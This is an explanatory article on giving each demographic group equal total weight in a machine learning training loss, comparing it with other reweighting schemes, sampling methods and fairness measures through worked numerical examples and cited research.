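# Equal weight for each demographic group in the training loss: the instance balance condition and its effects on accuracy and fairness

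## Two ways to count people in a training loss

Equal group weight means training a machine learning model so that each demographic group in the training data has the same total influence on the result, however many people the group contains. Ordinary training gives each person the same influence, so a group nine times as large has nine times the influence. Developers consider equal group weight when they suspect that a model will serve a small group badly. A lender might consider it, for example, if nine-tenths of its past customers came from one ethnic group and one-tenth from another. The change takes only a few multiplications, but its effect on the finished model is harder to predict and depends a good deal on the data and the kind of model.

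### Loss, weight and group

The lender's model is a formula that takes facts about an applicant, such as income and payment history, and returns a probability that the applicant will repay. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters. To train the model, a developer collects past cases and has a computer adjust the parameters until the predictions fit the known outcomes. Each past case is a sample, and its outcome (repaid or defaulted) is its label.

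The loss of a sample measures how wrong the prediction was. The simplest version is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, a smoother loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. If a customer repaid and the model had predicted a 90% chance of repayment, that customer adds about 0.11 to the total. The amount rises to 0.69 at 50% and 2.30 at 10%, so cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

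Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, define the training error in the usual way, as the sum of the samples' losses divided by the number of samples. Training searches for the parameters that minimize this average. The average is well justified if the samples are drawn at random from the population the model will be used on, because for any given model it is then an unbiased estimate of the expected loss in that population.

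A demographic group is a set of samples that share an attribute, such as sex, race or age band. A sample weight is a number that multiplies one sample's loss before the losses are summed. A weight of 2 has the same effect on the sum as including the sample twice. In per-sample weighting, the default, every weight is 1.

### The two formulas

Write n for the number of samples, G for the number of groups, n_g for the number of samples in group g, and L_g for the average loss within group g. The losses in group g add up to n_g × L_g. Adding the groups together and dividing by n gives the ordinary average loss in another form:

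L = Σ_g (n_g / n) L_g

This is the same quantity as before, sorted by group to show that each group's average loss counts in proportion to the group's size. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) used training images of street scenes with 2,724 pedestrians labelled as lighter-skinned and 789 labelled as darker-skinned. The paper points out that a subset about 3.5 times larger will have up to 3.5 times the impact on the loss.

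Equal group weight replaces the fraction n_g/n with 1/G:

L_equal = (1/G) Σ_g L_g

Each group has equal weight in the loss when every sample i in group g has weight w_i = n / (G × n_g). Multiplying the group's summed loss, n_g × L_g, by this weight gives n × L_g / G, and dividing by n leaves L_g / G. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) use the same objective in *Balancing out Bias*, where they call it "balanced demographics" and also derive it by splitting the average loss into subsets.

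### A worked example

Suppose a training set has 900 majority samples and 100 minority samples. Giving the two groups equal weight means each majority sample gets weight 1000 / (2 × 900) = 0.556, and each minority sample gets 1000 / (2 × 100) = 5, so each group has a total weight of 500. If the average loss is the same in both groups, the minority's share of the total loss rises from 10% to 50%.

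Suppose the search for parameters has narrowed to two candidate models, and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority errors (of 900) | 45 (5%) | 72 (8%) |
| Minority errors (of 100) | 25 (25%) | 10 (10%) |
| Per-sample loss | 0.070 | 0.082 |
| Loss with equal group weight | 0.150 | 0.090 |
| Overall accuracy | 93.0% | 91.8% |
| Average of the two group accuracies | 85% | 91% |

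Model A has the lower loss under per-sample weighting, and Model B has the lower loss under equal group weight. Switching from A to B prevents 15 errors on minority members but adds 27 on majority members, or 1.8 for each one prevented. Under per-sample weighting, such a trade lowers the loss only if this ratio is below 1. Under equal group weight, it lowers the loss if the ratio is below 9, because each minority member has 9 times the weight of a majority member.

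The 10% and 50% figures are shares of the weight. A group with a higher average loss contributes a larger share of the loss than its share of the weight. In Model A, the minority accounts for 25 of the 70 errors, which is 36% of the per-sample loss. With equal group weights, it accounts for 83% of the loss.

When each group gets equal weight, each person's weight also depends on how the groups are defined. If the majority is split into two groups of 450, each of the three groups gets a third of the total weight. The minority's share drops from 50% to 33%, and the weight of each of its members drops from 5 to 3.33, even though the samples are the same.

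Weights change how much emphasis people receive in training without adding information about them. A weight of 5 makes 100 people count as much as 500 in the loss, but the data still describe only 100 people. Wilson and colleagues argue that the common complaint of "too little data" mixes up two problems. A small subset gives less statistical certainty, and it also tends to receive less emphasis during training. Weighting directly addresses only the second problem.

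### The instance balance condition

What the weights in the example have in common is that they sum to the same number in each group. As a formula, with c standing for any positive constant:

Σ_{i in g} w_i = c for every group g

This is the instance balance condition. Equal group weight satisfies it with c = n/G, which was 500 above and keeps the average weight at 1. Other constants also satisfy it. Chai and Wang (2022), in *Fairness with Adaptive Weights*, set c to the size of the largest group, which in the example would give weights of 1 and 9. The ratio between the weights is unchanged, and the loss is the same as if a developer had entered each minority sample nine times. Multiplying every weight by the same factor does not change which parameters minimise the loss, though it can matter in practice when another part of training has a fixed scale, such as a penalty on large parameter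 values.

The condition fixes each group's total weight but not how that weight is distributed within the group. Half of the minority could have weight 10 and the other half weight 0, and the sum would still be 500. Equal group weight is the simplest way to meet the condition, since it gives every member of a group the same weight. Chai and Wang's adaptive weights also meet it, but they give more weight to samples that the model is more likely to get wrong.

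"Instance balance" is not a standard term, and no particular paper appears to have coined it. Chai and Wang use the term "group balance". Other common names are group-weighted training and inverse-frequency weighting, the latter because the weight is proportional to 1/n_g. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) uses "inverse probability weighting" and describes it as the most common choice of weights for groups that are poorly represented in the data. Some of these terms have other meanings elsewhere. In *Improving Identity-Robustness for Face Models* (2023), inverse frequency weighting balances positive and negative labels, not demographic groups. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019), "instance-balanced sampling" means that every example has the same chance of selection, which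 is the per-sample default and nearly the opposite of the condition above. Joint balancing and Kamiran–Calders reweighing are related methods, but they hold different totals equal.

### Where the weights come from

The underlying idea is importance weighting, which is used to estimate a property of one population from a sample of another. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, cite statistical work from 1952 and 1953 for it. According to Kimura and Hino, Shimodaira applied such weights to training losses in 2000, and later researchers weighted each sample in inverse proportion to the frequency of its subpopulation. Fairness researchers adopted the same method for under-represented demographic groups.

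An importance weight is the target share divided by the actual share. In the example, this gives 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for the minority and 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.556 for the majority, the same weights as before. Giving groups equal weight therefore means training for a population in which all groups are the same size and the distribution within each group is the same as in the data.

If the lender's future applicants will be half and half, and the old records are lopsided because the minority rarely applied, equal group weights correct a skewed sample. But if the minority will make up a tenth of future applicants, as it does in the records, the sample is already representative, and the weights make the training loss less representative of the population the model will serve. A developer may still have good reasons to use the weights, but those reasons would concern fairness and would not follow from the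 statistical argument for importance weighting.

### Different yardsticks

Overall accuracy is the share of people for whom the prediction is right, so it gives each person equal weight, while the average of the group accuracies gives each group equal weight. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) follows a common convention in which "average accuracy" weights each group by its size in the training data, so readers can't tell from the word "average" alone which measure a paper is using.

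Per-sample weighting minimises the per-sample loss, so on the training data, with the same set of candidate models, equal group weight can at best tie with it on that measure. Likewise, per-sample weighting can at best tie with equal group weight on the group average. Each method is therefore almost bound to do worse on the other's measure. When judging a claim that equal group weight reduces accuracy, only results on new people, or results for each group separately, tell us much.

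Lahoti and colleagues report several AUC figures for each method, and the methods rank differently depending on which figure is used. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. On a standard income-prediction dataset, ordinary training had a higher overall AUC (0.898) than a rival method that concentrates on high-loss samples (0.874). For the smallest group, the rival method had the higher AUC, at 0.891 compared with 0.875 for ordinary training.

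### Measures of fairness

Neither loss formula measures fairness, so researchers compute fairness measures separately after training. Two of these require only the accuracy for each group. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group, which is 75% for Model A and 90% for Model B. The accuracy gap is the difference between the model's highest and lowest group accuracies, which is 20 percentage points for Model A and 2 for Model B.

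Average accuracy can hide poor accuracy for some groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) describes neural networks that are highly accurate on average yet consistently fail on atypical groups. In an experiment with groups defined by race and income, *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports that ordinary training had 55% accuracy on average and 8% for the worst group, with a gap of more than 90 points between groups.

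Equal group weight does not directly optimize either measure. A model with group accuracies of 99% and 71% has a higher group average (85%) than a model with 84% for both groups, because a point gained by the better-off group counts as much as a point gained by the worse-off one. The accuracy gap does not measure how accurate a model is overall, so a model that is right 60% of the time for every group has a gap of zero.

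The other measures depend on which errors the model makes. Demographic parity means equal rates of positive predictions across groups, as when a lender approves 30% of the applicants in each. Hardt, Price and Srebro object in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another. They add that this can happen naturally when one group has little training data.

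The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that the model misses. If 40 minority applicants would have repaid and the model rejects 10 of them, the rate is 25%. The remaining 75% is the true positive rate. Among applicants who would have defaulted, the false positive rate is the share that the model approves.

Equalized odds requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be equal across groups. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives an example that violates both conditions, with true positive rates of 0.7 and 0.4 and false positive rates of 0.2 and 0.4. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates, and therefore equal false negative rates.

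Equal true positive rates don't guarantee equal accuracy between groups, although *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) presents them as a way to achieve it. Even equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates, doesn't guarantee it. Suppose that in both groups a model approves 90% of the people who would repay a loan and 30% of those who would default, which satisfies equalized odds exactly. If half of one group and a tenth of the other would repay, the model's accuracy is 80% for the first group and 72% for the second.

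## Which quantities different weighting schemes balance

Researchers use "reweighting" for several weighting schemes. Under equal group weighting, a person's weight depends only on their group. Most of the other schemes also use the person's label, and some leave a small group's share of the total weight unchanged. A result about one scheme may therefore not hold for another.

To compare the schemes, suppose again that group A has 900 people and group B has 100. Group A has 450 positives and 450 negatives, so its base rate (the share of the group whose true label is positive) is 50%. Group B has 20 positives and 80 negatives, so its base rate is 20%. Across both groups, 470 of the 1,000 people are positive, or 47%.

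A cell is a combination of group and label, such as the positives in group B. Every scheme below gives everyone in a cell the same weight, so each scheme is fully described by four weights, one per cell. In the formulas, n_gy is the number of people in group g with label y, n_y is the number with label y across all groups, and K is the number of labels, here 2.

### The schemes and their formulas

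Equal group weighting gives everyone in A a weight of 0.556 and everyone in B a weight of 5, regardless of label. The base rates therefore stay at 50% and 20%, and group membership still helps to predict the label. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) note more generally in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that equalizing the groups can help when one is under-represented but does not make group and label independent.

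Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, start from a different problem. They have in mind training data that record biased decisions, such as the files of an employment bureau whose clients favored white men for senior posts. Their weights remove the association between group and label. The weight of a cell is the share of people it would contain if group and label were independent, divided by the share it actually contains:

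w = (n_g × n_y) / (n × n_gy)

Group B makes up 10% of the people in the example, and 47% of all people are positives, so if group and label were independent, 4.7% of people would be positives in B. The actual figure is 2%, so each of B's positives gets a weight of 4.7/2 = 2.35. B's negatives get 0.6625, A's positives 0.94 and A's negatives 1.06. Both groups now have a weighted base rate of 47%, but their total weights are still 900 for A and 100 for B. The 80 negatives among B's 100 members count for less than they did before weighting.

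Kamiran and Calders illustrate the method with ten job applicants, of whom four of the five men and two of the five women were successful. The weights are 1.5 for successful women, 0.67 for unsuccessful women, 0.75 for successful men and 2 for unsuccessful men. Equal group weight would change nothing here, because the groups are the same size. Conversely, if group B had 50 positives and 50 negatives, every Kamiran–Calders weight would be 1, while equal group weight would still multiply B's losses by 5.

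Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021) designed *FairBalance* with equalized odds in mind. It gives each person a weight of n_g / n_gy, which makes positives and negatives count equally within each group. In the example, the weights are 2 for everyone in A, 5 for B's positives and 1.25 for B's negatives. Halving them brings the average weight back to 1. Like Kamiran–Calders reweighing, FairBalance leaves the ratio between the group totals at nine to one, but it sets the weighted base rate in both groups to 50% instead of the overall rate of 47%.

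FairBalanceVariant, from the same paper, weights each example by 1 / n_gy. Without the group's size in the numerator, all four cells have the same total weight, so the scheme is joint balancing apart from a constant factor. Yu and colleagues observe that FairBalance and the variant would produce the same model if each group's data were independent of the other groups' data. Real datasets do not quite satisfy that assumption, so the choice between them matters.

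The remaining scheme, which Han and colleagues call conditional balance, gives the groups equal total weight within each label. Among the 470 positives, A and B each get a total weight of 235, and among the 530 negatives they each get 265. The overall mix of labels stays at 47% positive.

| Scheme | Weight | A positive | A negative | B positive | B negative | Group totals (A, B) | Weighted base rates (A, B) | Instance balance condition |
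|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-sample weighting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 900, 100 | 50%, 20% | Not met |
| Equal group weight | n / (G × n_g) | 0.556 | 0.556 | 5 | 5 | 500, 500 | 50%, 20% | Met |
| Kamiran–Calders reweighing | n_g × n_y / (n × n_gy) | 0.94 | 1.06 | 2.35 | 0.6625 | 900, 100 | 47%, 47% | Not met |
| Balancing within each label | n_y / (G × n_gy) | 0.522 | 0.589 | 11.75 | 3.3125 | 500, 500 | 47%, 47% | Met |
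| FairBalance (rescaled) | n_g / (K × n_gy) | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 900, 100 | 50%, 50% | Not met |
| Joint balancing, FairBalanceVariant (rescaled) | n / (G × K × n_gy) | 0.556 | 0.556 | 12.5 | 3.125 | 500, 500 | 50%, 50% | Met |

The scheme in each row determines how much total weight each group gets and what mix of labels the group has after weighting. Equal group weight changes only the totals, while Kamiran–Calders reweighing and FairBalance change only the mix. The other two schemes change both. Multiplying the Kamiran–Calders weights by 0.556 in group A and 5 in group B gives the weights for balancing within each label, and multiplying the FairBalance weights by the same factors gives the weights for joint balancing.

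Findings about Kamiran–Calders reweighing or FairBalance therefore do not simply carry over to equal group weight. In both schemes group B still has a tenth of the total weight, so any effect they have on a model's predictions comes from changing the mix of labels. Joint balancing is closer because it meets the instance balance condition. But if a joint-balancing experiment helps the small group, we can't tell from the result alone whether the extra weight on the group or the new mix of labels was responsible.

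Han and colleagues also propose a scheme aimed at equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates across groups. It balances the groups among the positives only and leaves every negative at weight 1. In the example, each positive gets weight 0.522 in A and 11.75 in B. The total weights are 685 for A and 315 for B, so the scheme does not meet the condition. It also reverses the order of the groups' base rates: B's was lower before weighting, but it rises to 75% while A's falls to 34%.

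### The same name for different weights

A weighting method's name doesn't reliably show which weights it uses. AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, has a function called "Reweighing" that implements the Kamiran–Calders scheme. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) also uses "reweighting" for a method with the Kamiran–Calders weights. Its worked example has ten candidates in a fire department's promotion exam, seven from one racial group and three from another. The two members of the smaller group who missed promotion each get a weight of 0.6, whereas equal group weight would give them 1.67 each.

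Schrouff and colleagues' use of "joint balancing" can also cause confusion, because they apply the term to two procedures that generally produce different data. Their formal definition weights the data by P(Y)P(Z)/P(Y,Z), where Y is the label and Z the group, which is the Kamiran–Calders formula in other notation. They also describe joint balancing as matching the number of samples in every cell. Both procedures make group and label independent. For groups A and B, the formula gives cell totals of 423, 477, 47 and 53, while matching the cells gives four equal totals. The two agree only if the groups are already the same size and the labels are already evenly split.

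A paper's weights meet the instance balance condition if and only if they add up to the same total in every demographic group, whatever the weighting scheme is called.

### Loss weights, repeated sampling and discarding

The formulas so far multiply each person's loss by a weight. A developer can aim for the same balance by changing how often people appear in training, either by repeating members of the small group or by discarding members of the large one. These methods differ in which people they keep and how noisy the training is.

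Loss weights keep everyone in the data and can take fractional values such as 2.35, which whole copies of a person cannot match exactly. For learning methods that do not accept weights, Kamiran and Calders therefore suggest drawing people at random, with replacement, until each cell reaches its target size. In their illustration with 40 people, cells of 8, 12, 12 and 8 all become cells of 10. They also propose a version that duplicates or removes the people closest to the boundary between a positive and a negative prediction, on the theory that discrimination most often affects borderline cases. This version produces the same cell totals but gives the extra influence to different people.

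If the developer draws the sample once and then trains on it, some of the data is never used. Giving A and B 500 places each means drawing 500 times with replacement from A's 900 members, and on average about 516 of them are never drawn. Redrawing the sample throughout training avoids this.

Neural networks usually train by stochastic gradient descent. The computer takes a small batch of samples, calculates the direction in which to change the parameters to reduce the loss on that batch (the gradient), takes a small step and repeats with a new batch. To balance groups, it can draw each sample by first picking a group at random, with equal chances, and then picking a member of that group. Yuan (2026) shows in *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* that, for image classes, the average step under this procedure follows the gradient of the unweighted mean of the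 class losses. With groups in place of classes, that mean is the loss that gives each group equal weight.

Loss weights and balanced sampling lead to the same step on average. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Upsample or Upweight?* that the two are equivalent if every step uses the full dataset, and that they differ in stochastic gradient descent because their steps vary by different amounts. They study multilingual data, with languages in place of demographic groups.

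Loss weighting produces rare, large steps for the smaller group, while balanced sampling produces more frequent steps of ordinary size. Suppose, for simplicity, that each step uses one person from group A or B, and that everyone's unweighted gradient has length 1. With loss weights, the step has length 5 with probability 0.1 and length 0.556 with probability 0.9, so its average squared length is 2.78. With balanced sampling, every step has length 1. *Constant Step Size Least-Mean-Square* (2014) similarly argues that weighting rare classes makes their gradients huge compared with the usual updates, which is likely to affect convergence, while sampling those classes more often leaves each gradient unchanged.

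The unevenness is worse in joint balancing, because the smallest cell is smaller than the smallest group. In the example, 2% of the people are positives from group B, so a random batch of 32 contains none of them about 52% of the time. When one appears, loss weighting makes that person count 22.5 times as much as a member of A.

Li and colleagues find that repeating scarce data speeds up convergence but raises the risk of overfitting, meaning that the model fits peculiarities of the training samples that do not hold for new cases. They propose repeating such data heavily at first and less later. In Yuan's most unbalanced dataset, the largest class had 500 images and the smallest had 5. Class-balanced sampling would use each of those five images about 22 times in 10,847 draws, the size of the training set. This sampling lowered accuracy even for the rare classes, which Yuan attributes to overfitting.

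A sampler can also balance the groups only partly. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* includes square-root sampling among its methods for image classes, where the chance of picking a class is proportional to the square root of its size. For groups of 900 and 100, the square roots are 30 and 10, so B would get 25% of the draws. This is equivalent to weights of 0.833 and 2.5, which do not meet the instance balance condition.

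Discarding is the simplest method and loses the most data. Equalizing group sizes means discarding 800 members of A, which leaves 200 of the 1,000 people. Joint balancing cuts every cell to the size of the smallest, which is 20, leaving 80 people. Han and colleagues report the effect on a dataset of about 257,000 short biographies, with two genders and 28 professions. Equalizing the genders left 237,000 biographies, because the two groups were already close in size. Their equal opportunity scheme left 37,000, and joint balancing left 5,000.

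*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) compares discarding samples from the larger class with weighting the loss, using a mathematical model of last-layer retraining, in which a developer refits only the final layer of a neural network. Discarding produces higher error for both classes because it leaves fewer samples per parameter. If the smaller class makes up 10% of the data, cutting the larger class to the same size reduces the number of samples per parameter to a fifth. The disadvantage disappears as the original data become plentiful relative to the number of parameters.

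Discarding can also change the scheme itself, because it can alter the overall share of positives. Suppose a developer balances groups A and B within each label by cutting A to match B. Each group then has 20 positives and 80 negatives, so the overall share of positives drops from 47% to 20%. The formula in the table would have kept it at 47%. To match that by discarding, the developer would also have to remove most of the negatives, leaving about 85 people.

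None of the three methods guarantees that the groups affect training equally. *Fairness via Group Contribution Matching* measures each subgroup's contribution through its gradients and finds that the contributions stay unequal even when every training step draws the same number of samples from each subgroup. A group's effect on a step depends on how large its members' gradients are and whether those gradients point the same way, and neither the weights nor the sample counts control these two factors.

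### How the groups are drawn

The earlier example of a majority split in two showed that equal group weighting depends on how the groups are defined. Merging groups can matter as much as splitting them.

Suppose a dataset contains three ethnic groups with 600, 300 and 100 members. If the groups are kept separate, their members get weights of 0.556, 1.11 and 3.33. A developer who wants to compare the smallest group with everyone else might merge the other two, which raises the smallest group's weight to 5 and halves the middle group's to 0.556. Kamiran and Calders simplify their data in this way, putting everyone outside the group of concern into a single "favored" category. If the developer instead merges the two smaller groups under a label such as "non-white", each member of the merged group gets a weight of 1.25. The smallest group's share of the total weight is then 12.5%, down from a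 third when all three groups were separate.

Treating attributes one at a time can hide poor performance. *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (Khani, Raghunathan and Liang, 2019) recounts an example from earlier work on "fairness gerrymandering", in which a model has very low loss for black men and white women but very high loss for black women and white men. The average losses are similar for black and white people, and for men and women.

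The obvious remedy is to treat each combination of attributes as a group. Yu and colleagues do this with sex and race, which gives them four groups. If the four groups have equal weight, then so do men and women, and so do the two racial categories, because each sex and each racial category contains two of the groups. But weights that balance sex and race separately may not balance their combinations.

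The problem is that the number of attribute combinations grows quickly. Han and colleagues note that k binary attributes produce 2^k groups. Saini and colleagues point out that schemes that also use a binary label need twice as many weights.

In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 people, half are women, a tenth are from an ethnic minority and a tenth are over 60, and the three attributes are independent. Crossing the attributes gives eight groups. The two largest have 405 members each, and each member has a weight of 0.309. The two smallest, older minority women and older minority men, have five members each, and each member has a weight of 25. These ten people are 1% of the dataset and have 25% of the total weight.

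Joint balancing can concentrate even more weight on one person. If only one of the five older minority women has a positive label, she is alone in her cell. With 16 cells, her weight is 62.5, which is 6.25% of the total. A clerical error in her record would matter as much as the same error in the records of more than 60 people under per-sample weighting. If a cell is empty, the formula would divide by zero, and no weight can balance a group without members. Ten binary attributes would give 1,024 groups, so with 1,000 people at least 24 would be empty.

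### Equal weight for every possible group

Khani and colleagues take the list of groups to its limit. They ask whether a finite sample can reveal the largest gap between any group's average loss and the average loss of the whole population. For a fixed model, they define the maximum weighted loss discrepancy as:

MWLD(w) = max_g w(g) × |average loss in g − average loss overall|

A group here is any rule that sorts people into members and non-members by their features and true label. Tenants under 30 who repaid a loan are a group, and so are people who match one exact record. The weight w(g), a number from 0 to 1, multiplies the group's loss gap, not anyone's loss in training, so it is not a sample weight. Setting w(g) to 1 for a few chosen groups, such as races and sexes, and 0 for all others gives the largest gap among the chosen groups.

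Khani and colleagues prove that no method can reliably estimate the result when every group in the population has a weight of 1. The proof requires only that the model's loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0 for some possible person and 1 for another.

The proof compares two populations whose random samples usually look the same. In the first, the model has a loss of exactly 0.3 for everyone, so all groups have the same average loss and the maximum gap is 0. The second is the same except that one person in a million is replaced, half by people with a loss of 0 and half by people with a loss of 1. The overall average barely changes, but the people with a loss of 1 form a group with a gap of 0.7. A random sample of 1,000 from the second population will miss all the replacements about 99.9% of the time. It then looks just like a sample from the first, so any estimate based on it must be badly wrong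 for at least one of the two populations. The same argument applies to larger samples if the replacements are made rarer.

The problem goes away if smaller groups get smaller weights. Khani and colleagues set w(g) to the group's share of the population raised to a power k, where 0 < k ≤ 1. Very small groups then can't affect the maximum much, so missing them does little harm. The maximum is also easy to calculate. After sorting the sample by loss, one only needs to check groups made up of everyone above or everyone below some cutoff, because one of these always has the largest weighted gap.

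The drawback is a weaker guarantee for small groups. A group's gap is at most the maximum weighted discrepancy divided by the group's weight. If the discrepancy is 0.1 and k is 1/2, a group with 25% of the population has a gap of at most 0.2. For a group with 1%, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing because losses range from 0 to 1.

Lowering k treats groups more equally but requires more data. The sample size in Khani and colleagues' guarantee grows as 1/ε^(2 + 2/k), where ε is the allowed error. Halving the error requires 16 times as many people when k is 1, and 64 times as many when k is 1/2. In their experiments on four standard fairness datasets, smaller values of k also led to larger differences between training and test discrepancy.

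Equal group weight is still possible under the impossibility result if the list of groups is short and fixed. A developer can estimate each listed group's average loss from its members, with a precision that depends on how many there are. But the result means that a developer cannot avoid choosing groups by treating every conceivable one equally. Khani and colleagues describe two other ways to limit the list. One is to count only groups above a minimum size. The other is to consider only subgroups that follow a structured set of rules and multiply each one's gap by its size.

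## How equal group weight moves errors between groups

Giving a group more weight in training favors models with lower loss on that group, even if their loss on other groups is higher. With two groups and a training loss minimized exactly, extra weight on the minority can't raise the minority's training loss or lower the majority's. The change can be zero or large enough to multiply the majority's error, depending on whether one model can fit both groups well.

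### A proof for two groups

Let p be the minority's share of the total weight, and let A and B be the average losses of the majority and the minority. Training minimizes (1 − p)A + pB. In the example with 900 majority and 100 minority samples, p is 0.1 under per-sample weighting and 0.5 under equal group weight.

Suppose a developer trains one model with share p and another with a larger share q, choosing from the same candidate models each time. Write A_p and B_p for the two groups' losses under the first model, and A_q and B_q for their losses under the second. Each model has the lowest loss for its own weights, so:

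(1 − p)A_p + pB_p ≤ (1 − p)A_q + pB_q

(1 − q)A_q + qB_q ≤ (1 − q)A_p + qB_p

Adding the two inequalities, collecting terms and dividing by q − p gives:

B_q − B_p ≤ A_q − A_p

If the minority's loss had risen, the majority's would therefore have risen at least as much, and the second model would be worse for both groups, which contradicts the second inequality. If the majority's loss had fallen, the minority's would have fallen at least as much, and the second model would be better for both groups, which contradicts the first. So the minority's loss falls or stays the same, and the majority's rises or stays the same.

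The same inequalities imply that the majority's average loss rises by at least p/(1 − p) times the fall in the minority's, and by at most q/(1 − q) times. When the minority's weight goes from 0.1 to 0.5, these limits are one-ninth and 1. Summed over all members, the majority's loss rises by between one and nine units for each unit the minority's falls. These are the same thresholds as in the earlier example with two candidate models, where the ratio was 1.8.

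Levelling down is also impossible under these conditions. If the minority's loss does not fall, the upper limit means that the majority's cannot rise.

The change can be abrupt. With only those two candidate models, training selects the same one until the minority's share of the weight passes one-sixth, and then it switches to the other.

### Where the guarantee stops

The proof assumes that training finds the exact minimum. If each run stops within a small amount ε of its minimum, the minority's loss could rise by as much as 3.5ε when its share goes from 0.1 to 0.5. A penalty on large parameter values also weakens the result. The minority's loss still can't rise relative to the majority's, but both losses could fall or both could rise.

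With a third group, the guarantee can fail even when the loss is minimized exactly. In one example, a model predicts a single number for everyone in three groups of 600, 300 and 100 people, with squared error as the loss. Outcomes average 0 in the two larger groups and 1 in the smallest. The best prediction is the weighted average of the outcomes, which is 0.1 under per-sample weighting and 0.33 under equal group weight. Equal group weight raises the middle group's share of the weight from 30% to 33%, but the squared distance between the prediction and that group's average rises from 0.01 to 0.11 because the prediction moves toward the smallest group's average.

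*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) proves a narrower result for any number of groups. If a developer moves weight toward one group and keeps the ratios among the other groups' weights fixed, that group's loss cannot rise. The two-group proof applies here because the other groups can be treated as one group with a fixed internal mix. Equal group weight usually changes those ratios too, so this result usually does not cover it.

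The guarantee also covers only the people in the training data. It would hold for the whole population if training could minimize the population's loss, but training uses only a sample. A model that fits 100 minority members more closely may be fitting peculiarities that the rest of the group doesn't share.

A lower loss does not guarantee higher accuracy. For example, suppose one model gives nine of ten minority members a 55% probability of their true outcome and the tenth a 1% probability, so it is right for nine. Another model gives eight of them 60% and two of them 45%, so it is right for eight. The second model has a lower average cross-entropy (0.57 versus 1.00), mostly because it avoids one very confident mistake, but it also has lower accuracy (80% versus 90%).

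### When there is nothing to trade

Martinez and colleagues also work out what weighted training produces with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any function of the features. For a yes-or-no outcome, the predicted probability for people with features x is:

h(x) = Σ_g μ_g p(x|g) r_g(x) / Σ_g μ_g p(x|g)

Here μ_g is group g's share of the weight, p(x|g) is how common the features x are within the group, and r_g(x) is the share of group members with those features whose outcome is positive. The prediction is a weighted average of the groups' rates r_g(x), and a group counts for more if it has more weight or if a larger share of its members have those features. The formula holds for cross-entropy and squared error on the probabilities.

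Suppose 70% of majority loan applicants with a certain income and payment history would repay, compared with 50% of minority applicants with the same profile. Suppose also that the profile is equally common in both groups. A model trained with per-sample weighting predicts a 68% chance of repayment for all of them, which is 2 points off for the majority and 18 points off for the minority. With equal group weight, the model predicts 60%, which is 10 points off for each group. A lender that approves applicants above 65% would go from approving everyone with this profile to rejecting everyone with it.

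The weights don't affect the predictions in two situations. If applicants with the same features repay at the same rate in both groups, the average is that rate whatever the weights are. If the features identify a person's group, only one group contributes to each prediction, so a profile found only in the minority gets a prediction of 50% under any positive weights. Martinez and colleagues show that in both situations each group gets the lowest loss that the features allow.

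Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, reach the same conclusion by plotting every pair of group errors that some algorithm could achieve. When group identity is an input, the achievable pairs form a rectangle, so a designer can pick each group's error without affecting the other's. When group identity is not an input, a designer may have to accept more error in one group to reduce it in the other.

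Giving the model the group as an input is therefore an alternative to weighting, but it has limits. Liang and colleagues note that the law may forbid it, as in college admissions in California and Michigan. A restricted model may also be unable to use the information fully. For example, a linear model with a group indicator can shift all its predictions for one group up or down, but it can't let income matter more in one group than in the other. A separate model for each group can do this, but each model learns only from its own group's data, which Martinez and colleagues warn could harm a group with little data.

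Two groups can have different errors even when there is no trade-off between them. If income and payment history predict repayment well for the majority and poorly for the minority, the minority will have a higher loss even with the best possible model. Liang and colleagues call the inputs "group-skewed" when one group has the higher error even under the algorithm that is best for it. They suggest this could happen if a hospital's records are more accurate for high-income patients than for low-income ones. Once the worse-off group has its lowest possible error, a designer can narrow the gap only by making predictions worse for the better-off group, with no benefit to the other. Exactly minimizing a loss that gives both groups some weight never does this, so no choice of such weights can close the gap.

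### The cost of weighting when one model fits everyone

If a single model can be right for both groups, weighting does not involve a trade-off between their accuracy. With a limited sample, the weights still change the result because they make it noisier.

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) studies models fitted to one population and used in another with a different mix of features. If the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true probabilities, leaving the data unweighted is best for large samples. If it is not, it is best for large samples to weight each example by how common its features are in the target population relative to the training population. With a moderate sample, the best weights lie between no weighting and these ratios.

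That result compared unweighted fitting only with other weightings. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024) extended it to finite samples above a certain size and to every estimation method. They prove that, for a broad class of correctly specified models, no method beats unweighted fitting by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For misspecified models, they show that weighting can have the best worst-case performance in some settings.

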